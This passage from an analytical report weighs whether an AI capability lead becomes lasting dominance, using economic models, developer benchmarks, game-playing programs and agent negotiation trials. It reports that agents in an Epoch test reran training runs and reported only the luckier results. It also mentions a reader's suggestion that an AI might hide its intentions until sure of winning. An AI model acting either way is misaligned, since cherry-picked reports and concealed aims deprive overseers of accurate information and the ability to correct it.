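The leader's wider use of AI produces experience that improves its technology, at a rate *β*, and better technology encourages wider use, at a rate *ρ*. The follower imitates the leader, which narrows the gaps in both use and technology, at rates *u* and *v*. If *u* and *v* are both positive, the gaps close when *uv* is greater than *βρ* and widen when it is smaller.

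Suppose that *u* and *v* are both 0.2, which would halve each gap in about three and a half years if nothing reinforced it. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.19, a lead eventually disappears, but a leader that starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment would still be about 8% ahead after twenty years. If they are both 0.21, the lead grows forever, but the same leader would be only about 12% ahead after twenty years. As with the Chicago reactor, an observer might wait a long time to find out which side of the threshold the system was on if it was close to it. If *β* and *ρ* are both 0.4, the same initial lead would pass a factor of 100 in about twenty years.

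The fade rate *u* can also be negative, which is how Sytsma represents self-improving AI. The technology gap then widens on its own, and the leader eventually pulls away, whatever the values of the other parameters.

Hardware adds another feedback loop. A bloc can't use more AI than its data centres can run, so a lead in deployment beyond the lead in hardware has no effect on learning. This limit slows the leader at first, but a richer bloc can build more data centres, so the model adds *μ* times the income gap to the hardware gap each year. The income gap is 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *z*) when hardware is plentiful and 0.3*k* + 0.7(*x* + *h*) when it is scarce.

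If capital adjusts quickly and the hardware gap fades at a rate *w*, this loop makes a lead grow when *βμ* is greater than *u*(*w* − *μ*). With *u* and *w* at 0.2 and *μ* at 0.1, *β* must be above 0.2. If *μ* is only 0.01, *β* must be above 3.8, far outside the range that Sytsma considers plausible. A *μ* of 0.1 corresponds to spending about 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, as in a wartime mobilisation. Worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025 was a few tenths of one percent of global output. So at these fade rates, reinvestment alone would make a lead permanent only after a very large increase in spending.

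If capital adjusts slowly, the income gap takes longer to open up, but this does not prevent the technology and deployment gaps from growing.

Sytsma ran 4,000 20-year simulations, 500 for each combination of head start (3, 6, 12 or 24 months) and speed of capital adjustment, and drew the other values for each run at random from wide ranges. In 21% of runs, the gap was the kind that closes. In another 28%, it was the kind that widens but had not reached a hundredfold difference in income by year 20, and the leader in those runs was on average only 30% richer. In the remaining 51%, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower, which is roughly what would happen if one economy grew by 30% a year for 20 years and the other by 3%.

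A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed. This follows from the equations, in which the starting gap does not affect whether a lead grows. The model also has no threshold at which a bloc's lead becomes decisive.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included self-improving AI. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for another 80, and the loop between technology and deployment accounted for the remaining two. Sytsma concludes from this that self-improving AI is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

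The logical point holds, but the percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew *u* evenly between −0.5 and 0.3, so about 62.5% of runs had self-improving AI by assumption, and all of those had to diverge. Of the roughly 1,500 other runs, the gap closed in more than half, and only 82, or about 5%, reached a hundredfold difference. The report also acknowledges that no historical evidence supports the ranges of *β* and *ρ*. With *u* and *v* at 0.2, most draws would diverge unless hardware prevented it, because two numbers picked evenly between 0 and 1 have a product above 0.04 about 83% of the time.

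The −0.5 comes from a chain of estimates. Sytsma starts with figures from the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who estimate that AI software doubles its efficiency every six months and that automated research could speed this up three to six times. Sytsma then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up. If the leader kept only a tenth, the limit would be about −0.2 and roughly 41% of runs would have self-improving AI. The calculation also gives an amount that the leader gains each year, whereas *u* multiplies the existing gap. A leader that worked at a constant higher speed would gain the same amount every year, so the logarithm of its lead would rise in a straight line instead of exponentially.

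The simulations also tested what the follower could do after falling behind by a factor of five. The strongest package of measures, which included tight controls on advanced chips, prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI but in only 12% of those with it. Acting earlier helped in both kinds of case, but it still rarely worked against self-improving AI.

Some of the model's assumptions favour divergence. The fade rates stay the same however large the gap becomes, although a follower with more to copy might catch up faster. Sytsma notes that faster catch-up at large gaps would make the lead level off at a very high but finite value. The model leaves out alliances and most trade between the blocs. It also assumes that AI does what its operators want, which excludes the possibility that the AI itself ends up in control. The main version treats AI as a perfect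 substitute for human workers, but Sytsma finds that a lead can still grow when substitution is imperfect.

A hundredfold income gap also falls short of dominance, and Sytsma takes no position on whether economic superiority would lead to political or military control.

### Diminishing returns and the case for convergence

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion based on how AI models learn. It compares a company whose spending on computing grows 3.6-fold each year with a "meek" developer who spends $1,000 on a model every year. The researchers expect the difference between their models to become small.

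Their measure is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text. It falls as the amount of computing *C* rises, following the scaling law

*L* = 1,070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

where 1.7 is a floor that no amount of computing can get below. Both developers benefit from cheaper hardware, which gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and from better algorithms, which make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The meek developer's effective computing therefore grows about 3.9-fold a year without any extra spending, while the company's grows 14-fold.

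The company's advantage in loss peaks at 0.20 after about 3.3 years. By then its loss is so close to the floor that more computing helps little, while the meek developer still has room to improve. The advantage falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By year ten, the company is spending more than 300,000 times as much as its rival. By year twenty, it would need over $100 trillion for one model, about the output of the world economy, so its spending would have to level off long before then. Gundlach and colleagues find that stopping the growth in spending earlier makes little difference to the advantage.

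The difference between two quantities that approach the same floor shrinks almost automatically. If we instead compare the models by the ratio of their distances above the floor, the company's lead never stops growing, and after ten years its model is about seven times closer to the floor than the meek developer's. We therefore need to know which comparison better reflects what the models can do.

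Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons for using the difference in loss. They fit an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and find that the gap in scores also rises and then falls. They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need in order to tell with 95% confidence which model predicts it better. Their formula gives 13 tokens (words or parts of words) when the gap is largest and about 220, still only a paragraph or two, after twenty years. A good enough judge could quickly identify a model that trails the leader by only 0.01 in loss.

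Small differences also matter more in long tasks, where one mistake can ruin the result. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without an error 37% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure is 0.6%. Gundlach and colleagues found that, in tasks with up to five steps, the leader's advantage lasted longer as the number of steps grew.

The assumption that everyone gets the better algorithms is just as important. If the company kept its algorithms secret and the meek developer gained only from cheaper hardware, the same scaling law would give a gap of 0.49 after ten years and 0.30 after twenty, compared with 0.09 and 0.01 when algorithms spread freely. Diminishing returns would still shrink the lead eventually, but much more slowly. The result of RAND's model also depends on how quickly the follower can copy the leader.

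Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion applies to newer training methods. Their scaling law describes models that imitate a fixed body of human text, but AI trained by trial and error, or on data from other AI systems, can learn things that this text doesn't contain. The researchers also make an exception for adversarial settings, where one agent looks for situations its opponent doesn't understand. A tiny difference in average performance can then have a large effect on who wins, as in a running race, and the side whose computing keeps growing might keep pulling ahead. This exception is serious because dominance concerns agents with conflicting interests.

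Their real-world evidence was mixed. On a harder version of MMLU, the best cheap models, priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, had been catching up with the best models overall. This is partly because the cost of running AI has fallen rapidly, which helps people who use models that someone else has trained. When they compared models by size, a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap appeared constant or growing.

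### Leads between AI developers up to late 2026

The gaps between AI developers have recently been small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reported in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's general capability index, with Google closer to them than at any time since February. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so this lag also roughly indicates how far China is behind the United States.

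Followers can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI and other American developers have accused Chinese companies of using their models in this way. Distillation is a form of the imitation that closes gaps in RAND's model. It works only while followers have access to the leaders' models, and it can bring followers closer to the leaders but would not obviously help them move ahead. A lead could last for years without growing or disappearing if followers kept copying the leaders' models as those models improved.

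A steady lag in months can also hide a growing gap in capability. If software doubles in efficiency every six months, the leader's software is about twice as efficient as that of a developer six and a half months behind. If progress became four times as fast and the lag stayed the same, it would be about twenty times as efficient. OpenAI's base models have improved much faster since early 2026 than in the years before, so the same lag may already mean a larger gap than it did in 2025. Developers also have unreleased models, which makes the true lags uncertain.

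Several developers now publish evidence on how much AI contributes to AI research. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents finish the company's own research tasks without human help. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that estimated success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

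Anthropic gave a similar account in June. According to The Decoder, it said that no AI could yet design its own successor without human help, but that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company also said that humans were making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its research with Claude.

A success rate of 46% doesn't mean that research goes 46% faster. Even if agents did half of all the work instantly, research would at most double in speed, because the other half would take as long as before. The remaining work may also be the hardest to automate. Epoch tested this by asking agents to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the human method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that each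 agent had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. At comparable training times, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by reusing older techniques. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckier results, so a person would have needed to check everything they claimed. Newer models that already knew about the human method did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents managed the engineering, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

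These tests may already understate what AI can do, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure. The feedback doesn't require AI to replace researchers completely. A company whose agents do a third of its work has some advantage over one whose agents do a tenth, unless its rivals can soon buy or copy the same agents.

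The record so far is consistent with imitation roughly keeping pace with the forces that widen a lead. Followers stay months behind, and several companies are close together at the front. This is weak evidence about the future because the figures cover a short period, the six-to-seven-month lag is for one field, and nobody has measured *R*, *β* or *ρ* well enough to say how far the industry is from a threshold. The strongest feedback in these models also requires AI that can do most of the research, and the available tests suggest it couldn't yet do that in 2026. Observations made before AI reaches that level can't rule out a lead that starts to grow afterward.

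## Matches between game-playing programs of unequal strength

Computer programs can play enough games to measure how often a weaker side wins. Researchers can also control a program's resources exactly, such as its training time and the size of its neural network, but they can't control an army's resources this way. In most of the games they have studied, playing strength rises smoothly with resources until play is nearly perfect. Chess matches in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces also show that skill can make up for more missing pieces than chess players used to think.

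### How much strength computing power buys

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex. The training method was AlphaZero, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved copies of the networks during training, had each pair play 1,024 games, and calculated Elo ratings from the results.

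At first, more computing power made no difference, because the programs played no better than at random. Then the best rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for training, until it levelled off at perfect play. In the range where ratings rose, a program with twice as much computing power as its opponent won roughly two-thirds of the games. A program could also make up for less training by searching more moves during the game. Performance never spiked suddenly, though Jones had wondered whether it would when a program discovered some key idea.

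In a very simple model, each player draws one random number for each unit of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute of its opponent again wins two-thirds of the time. The model works like the patent contest described earlier, so it follows Tullock's formula with an exponent of 1. Jones thought the model's agreement with the game results might be a coincidence.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, calculated an exponent of about 1.3 from Jones's data. They then trained their own AlphaZero programs on Connect Four and Pentago, a game in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. The exponent for compute was 0.55 in both games. The programs' strength again rose steadily until it was close to that of perfect or near-perfect programs.

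These exponents are measured values of *m* in Tullock's formula. With an exponent of 1.3, a program with twice its opponent's compute scores 71%, and one with ten times as much scores 95%. With an exponent of 0.55, the figures are 59% and 78%, and reaching 95% would take about 210 times as much compute. Neumann and Gros don't know why Hex is so different. The cause might be the game itself, or that Jones made the networks deeper as well as wider.

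Even a gradual advantage becomes overwhelming if the gap in resources is large enough. At 500 points per tenfold increase, a Hex program with a thousand times its opponent's compute would be 1,500 points ahead, and the opponent would win about one game in 5,600. The advantage would grow to this size without crossing a threshold, as long as the board is big enough that the stronger program doesn't reach perfect play first.

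Later work found that more resources can also make a program worse. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros trained programs on checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture seeds from a board. Strength increased with network size up to a point, then abruptly started to fall. Perfect play doesn't explain the fall, because Oware programs trained with different settings reached higher ratings. Both games usually end with a nearly empty board, so the same endgame positions come up often. The larger Oware networks got better at these easy positions and seemed to lose what they had learned about the opening, which matters more. Jones's smooth curve therefore doesn't hold for all games, though the exception is a sudden decline in strength rather than a sudden gain.

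### A three-part curve of skill

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, proposed a general curve for how an agent's skill at a particular game depends on its general ability, *g*. Below some level *g*₁ the agent is too weak to play, so extra ability makes no difference. Above a higher level *g*₂ it has nothing left to gain. Between the two, skill rises in a straight line:

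skill = *E*₁ + *α*(*g* − *g*₁)

Here *E*₁ is the skill of an agent that can't really play, and *α* is how much each point of general ability adds to skill at the game. Suppose *g*₁ is 1,000, *g*₂ is 1,300 and *α* is 2. Two agents with general abilities of 1,100 and 1,200 are then 200 Elo points apart at the game, so the better one scores 76%. Two agents at 1,300 and 1,400 are evenly matched, and so are two at 800 and 900, although each pair is also 100 points apart in general ability.

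The researchers tested the curve on a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 16 can't lose, because whatever the opponent adds, the player can then bring it to 21. By the same reasoning, 11, 6 and 1 are also safe, so a player who goes first and knows this always wins.

Engels and colleagues gave various language models the rules of the game and asked them to write programs to play it. They measured the models' general ability by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. The programs' skill was flat among the weakest models, rose in the middle, and was flat again once the models had found the winning strategy. This is a weak test, because skill was almost bound to level off in a game with one simple trick. Some of the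 weaker models also didn't fit the curve well, perhaps because the votes partly reflect which answers people like.

The curve is still useful for thinking about capability gaps. It has two corners but no jumps, so an agent just above *g*₁ plays hardly any better than one just below it. How much further improvement helps changes at each corner.

### When the best programs stop beating each other

Chess programs may already play so well that even a stronger program would rarely beat them. Uski, in *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, ran two versions of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess program, against each other from the normal starting position. When each side had one minute plus 0.6 seconds per move, 98 of 100 games were draws. With twice as much time, all 100 were draws. Correspondence players who use computer help have had similar results. In the forum thread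 *Chess is a Draw*, one player described a master-level tournament in which every game finished so far had been a draw. However, two versions of one program could share weaknesses, so Uski's result doesn't prove that nothing could beat Stockfish.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) reduces draws by starting games from openings that favour one side, with each program playing both sides in turn. According to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, 81 of the 100 games in a 2019 final were draws, compared with 36 in the 2026 final, which Stockfish won 59–41. The drop is probably due in large part to more uneven openings. The better program is more likely to win from the favoured side and to draw from the other side. Stockfish's developers report that version 19 is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times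 as many pairs of games as it loses.

The same two programs can get nearly equal results from a balanced starting position and clearly unequal results from an unbalanced one. The limit on what skill can achieve therefore depends on the starting position as well as the rules.

### How much material skill can replace

Chess players have long used handicaps, or "odds", to make games between unequal players interesting. The stronger player starts without a piece. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal used odds to test the idea that a much more intelligent AI would beat humanity however few resources it had. titotal is an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100, and the chess program Stockfish 14 is rated about 3,549. The Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning a normal game against Stockfish.

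With an extra queen, titotal won nine games out of ten by avoiding big mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, a player with an extra queen starts with 39 points against 30, or 30% more. After both sides lose their bishops and knights, the lead is 27 to 18, or 50% more, and fewer pieces are left to set traps with.

When Stockfish played without its two bishops, titotal won about half the games. When it played without a rook instead, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before managing a draw, and needed around 30 more to get a win. A rook is worth only a point less than two bishops by the usual count, but it starts in the corner and often does little until late in the game. An extra resource is worth little to a player who can't use it in time, and titotal had usually lost most of the advantage by then.

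titotal concluded that some shortage of resources will defeat any level of intelligence. Critics objected that Stockfish was the wrong program for the test. It chooses moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, and a player who is a queen down loses to perfect replies whatever it does. It therefore has little reason to set traps that a human might fall into. Nor did its developers train it for games that start without a queen.

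*Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference between playing safely and exploiting an opponent. Choosing at random is safe because no opponent can exploit it, but it doesn't exploit the opponent's habits either. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, though the opponent may notice and switch to scissors.

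The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another open-source program, built versions that play odds games in a similar way. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* gives a rating of about 1,800 on the chess site Lichess for an early version that played without its queen. titotal's Lichess rating in similar games was 1,600, which implies a score of about 24% against this version, compared with 90% against Stockfish.

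Later versions were much better. By the end of 2025, a human with an extra queen needed to be close to the strength of an international master, one rank below grandmaster, to break even in fast games, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the programs on home computers, reported Leela's matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess. The table shows these results and others that Kaufman reported for the Leela project.

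| Leela plays without | Opponent | Time for each player | Result for Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | A few minutes | Won 14–2 |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| A rook | Top-50 grandmasters | Mostly 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| A rook | Strong club players and masters | 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
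| A queen, opponent without a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |
| A queen | Nakamura | Shorter still | Drew the match |

Xiong's result came from a prize challenge in early 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that no other participant achieved a winning score, although several were grandmasters. The program used a network trained to play without a rook, so a network trained for this exact handicap might do better.

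Extra time helped the humans a great deal. In the games without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in fast chess and 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. The comparison isn't exact, because the opponents' average rating was 2,714 in the fast games and 2,166 in the slow ones, but even against only the titled players in Jerusalem, Leela performed at just 2,417. Kaufman estimated that in slow games an international master rated about 2,400 would break even with an extra rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2,600 with an extra knight. Skill can make up for less thinking time as well as for missing pieces. In 2020, the developers of Stockfish 11 estimated that it could match the human world champion with a thousandth of the champion's time.

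In these games, the more capable the weaker side already is, the more it gains from a given advantage in resources, such as an extra piece. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman valued an extra knight at around 1,000 rating points for an international master, about 600 for a player rated 1,800 and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, who is likely to lose the extra piece through a blunder.

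Leela can win from a lost position only because its opponents make mistakes. In Jerusalem, players with an extra rook won only when they scored at least 97% on Lichess's measure of accuracy. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until the opponent made one serious error that made the game close, and then a few small errors decided it. A perfect player with an extra queen would presumably win every time, however strong the opponent.

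The results also depend on whether the human is trying to win or draw. In the prize challenge, players found it fairly easy to draw by repeating moves, since Leela usually allowed this when it was far behind. After Nakamura's match, an amateur rated about 2,080 on Lichess played 14 games with an extra rook, drawing five and winning none. In some of the draws, he blocked the position and moved his king back and forth for dozens of moves. A weaker side may need much less extra material to draw than to win.

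Much of the other evidence comes from casual online games, in which not everyone tries hard. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts such games by the human's rating at each of a dozen handicaps, and its author thinks the figures are biased in Leela's favour. In the Jerusalem event, prize money and supervision made serious play more likely and cheating harder.

Go is better suited to handicaps, because the weaker player can start with any number of extra stones on the board. In 2018 the Chinese program Fine Art gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won. One player has informally reported that the open-source program KataGo, running on a home computer, can now give top professionals three or four stones and play them about evenly.

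### Cycles and exploitable weaknesses

An Elo rating describes each player with a single number, so it can't represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. For example, if three programs play only rock, only paper and only scissors, each always beats one opponent and always loses to the other. All three get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even match between any two of them, although the result is certain.

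Chess programs may form a weak version of such a cycle, but the evidence is thin. Uski (2026) noted in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* that Leela Chess Zero scored 50% against Stockfish in the 2026 TCEC qualifying division. Reckless reached the final instead of Leela and lost heavily, with 41 points out of 100. Another forum member, Uri Blass, pointed out that the division has too few games for its results to be strong evidence. Leela had lost the six previous finals to Stockfish with between 41.5 and 48 points, similar to or somewhat better than Reckless's score.

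Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat the Go program KataGo, and in 2023 they reported that it won more than 97% of games against a version with superhuman strength. It won by luring KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to detect, rather than by playing Go well. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. An earlier version of the attacking program, which beat KataGo at weaker settings, lost to an amateur whom KataGo would have easily beaten. KataGo's developers and others have since tried to remove the weakness through further training, but newly trained attackers still found ways to win.

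Chess players have found weaknesses in Leela too. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes beating the version that starts without a knight by using an old opening line. Leela plays well with that handicap when the position stays closed, but it doesn't avoid standard openings that lead to more open positions.

### From board games to open-ended rivalry

The loser of a chess game starts the next one with a full set of pieces. These matches therefore provide a lot of evidence about how resources become capability and how capability wins contests, but none about whether winning leads to lasting dominance. If the winner kept every captured piece for the next game, even a small difference in skill could eventually leave one side with everything, as in the gambler's ruin problem.

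A game's rules also limit how much better than its opponent a program can become. Jones found that each step up in the size of the Hex board increased the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold. Real rivalries have far more options than any board game, so a ceiling like the one in chess may be too high to protect a weaker side much. But luck and hidden information can make the better side's advantage less reliable, and real opponents can negotiate.

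titotal accepts that a real conflict would let a more intelligent side invent technology and turn its enemies against each other, and that the 30% extra material that was enough in chess would be far too little. A reader added that an AI might hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, which would leave humans no chance to use their greater resources. In chess, both players know from the first move that they are playing. The odds games do support titotal's general point that intelligence doesn't win regardless of resources. But the estimate of how many resources it takes was wrong even for chess, once people built a program for the task.

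The attacks on KataGo suggest that a very high rating doesn't rule out a fatal weakness. But Wang and colleagues found KataGo's by training against a fixed copy that they could play as often as they liked. People facing a more capable rival in the real world might get only a few attempts, and the rival could learn from each one.

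## Trials in which language models bargain and compete

In trade, unlike in chess, both sides can gain and either can walk away. Researchers have recently run large trials in which language models bargain over goods or play unfamiliar strategy games against each other. The stronger model usually does better, often by a modest amount, and its lead tends to grow as the game gets more complicated. None of the trials found a capability gap beyond which the weaker side loses everything, but few compared enough models to find one.

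### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents spent a week in December 2025 buying and selling the belongings of Anthropic employees. Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered, and each received a budget of $100. Claude, the company's language model, interviewed them for a few minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting anyone.

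Four copies of this market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent that used Opus or one that used Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met afterwards to hand over the goods. Participants completed a survey before learning which market was real and that some agents had used a weaker model.

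Models were assigned to people at random, so better belongings or more eager owners are unlikely to explain the differences in the table. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
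| Price of the same item, sold once by each model | $3.64 higher | 1.1% |
| Price received as seller, allowing for the buyer's model | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer, allowing for the seller's model | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 37.8% |

The effects on price are statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the effects on the chance of a sale and on satisfaction are not. Some individual price differences were large. A lab-grown ruby sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $35 when Haiku was. Opus asked for $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku asked for $40 and then accepted less. A broken folding bicycle, with the same buyer and seller in both markets, sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

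Most differences were smaller. The average price in the four markets was $20.05 and the median was $12, so an Opus agent typically gained or saved about an eighth of the average price, or a little over a fifth of the median. By these estimates, the same item would cost $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus, because the selling and buying advantages add together. Anthropic cautions that the agents chose their own deals, so the figures may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities. The caution is fair if the figures are meant to measure haggling alone, but finding good opportunities is also part of being a capable trader.

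The two extra deals are harder to interpret. Participants averaged about 5.7 deals per market, so two more is a big difference. But each person listed about eight items, so a 6.6-percentage-point higher chance of selling each one adds only about half a sale. The other extra deals were presumably purchases, and buying more isn't always better, as when one employee's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned.

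### Dominance or a modest edge

Changing the price by an eighth can greatly change how two traders split the gain from a trade, because that gain can be much smaller than the price. Suppose a seller would accept $15 for a lamp and a buyer would pay $25. A deal creates a gain of $10, and a price of $20 splits it equally. If a better agent raises the price by $2.68, or 13%, the seller gets $7.68 of the gain, more than three times the buyer's $2.32.

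The buyer in this example is still better off with the lamp than without it. This advantage isn't dominance as this report uses the word, because the stronger agent can't dictate what the weaker one gets. Any agent in Project Deal could turn down a bad offer, and a participant with a weak agent could, in principle, switch to a better one the next day.

However, someone who doesn't notice the losses has no reason to switch. Participants also rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that it favoured neither side. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, though an average near the middle could also result from deals that were unfair in opposite directions. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred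 Haiku's.

Tossing 28 coins would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. So the survey is only weak evidence that people could tell the difference, but it was too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Many of the extra deals were probably purchases of uncertain value, so some people who preferred their Haiku results may have been right.

Small losses like these could add up. A household that did $10,000 of buying and selling a year through a weaker agent, and lost an eighth of the value of each deal, would be $1,250 a year worse off. The real figure would probably be much lower, because most shops have fixed prices and a buyer who can check the going rate is hard to overcharge.

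The gains could also compound if a trader reinvested them. If a dealer's Haiku agent bought goods for $20 and resold them for $20, then at the differences measured in the experiment, an Opus agent would buy the same goods for $17.55 and resell them for $22.68, a profit of 29%. After nine rounds of putting everything into new stock, a dealer with the Opus agent would have ten times as much money, while a dealer with the Haiku agent would have made nothing. In practice, the Opus dealer would run out of bargains and rivals would get the same agent, so the example only shows how a seemingly modest edge in each deal could become a very large difference in wealth.

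Better agents might also reduce inequality. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Financial Times report, quotes the negotiation researcher Michelle Vaccaro, who says capable models could give skilled representation to people who have never had the time or money for it. She says they could also reinforce existing advantages if the people with the most resources are the main users of the strongest agents.

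### Instructions, information and the choice of model

Careful instructions didn't seem to help agents in Project Deal. If they could make up for a weaker model, the capability gap would matter less. Sellers who told their agents to bargain hard got about $6 more per item, but they had also started by asking for about $26 more. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference fell to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who gave their agents the same instruction didn't pay less. The agents did follow instructions, and one conducted all its business in the assigned role of an exasperated cowboy down on his luck.

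*Project Swap* (Anthropic, 2026), a more controlled sequel, reached a similar conclusion. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about their taste in reading. Their agents then pitched and haggled on a trading floor to find everyone a book to take home. Each participant also ranked ten books, which the researchers used to score how well the agent had represented that person. The researchers later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did.

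Instructions still had some effect. Agents told to be tough did slightly better, according to 凤凰网, while some of the more cooperative ones deliberately accepted books that ranked lower on their lists so that every agent could get one. The division therefore depends on an agent's goals as well as its skill, since a strong negotiator that wants everyone to get a book won't take all it can.

The agents in Project Swap traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. After the short chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs of books, while guessing would give 50%. This limits what bargaining skill can achieve. Suppose two books are available and the agent tries to get the one it thinks its owner prefers. The owner would end up with the better book 61% of the time if the agent always succeeded and 39% of the time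 if it always had to take the other, a difference of only 22 percentage points.

The largest trial so far tested how instructions affect negotiating agents. Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held an international competition in which entrants wrote prompts for agents that negotiated with each other in a round-robin tournament. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that the competition drew entrants from more than 40 countries and produced more than 180,000 negotiations. Warmer agents got better results, although many entrants had expected a ruthless agent to do best. Aggressive agents sometimes got very good terms, but they were more likely to end up with no deal.

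Suppose an aggressive agent gets 70% of the gains when it reaches a deal but does so only 60% of the time. It averages 42% of the available gains, while an agent that settles for half and reaches a deal 90% of the time averages 45%. Because the other side can refuse, demanding a larger share can reduce an agent's average gains, even when it is the better haggler.

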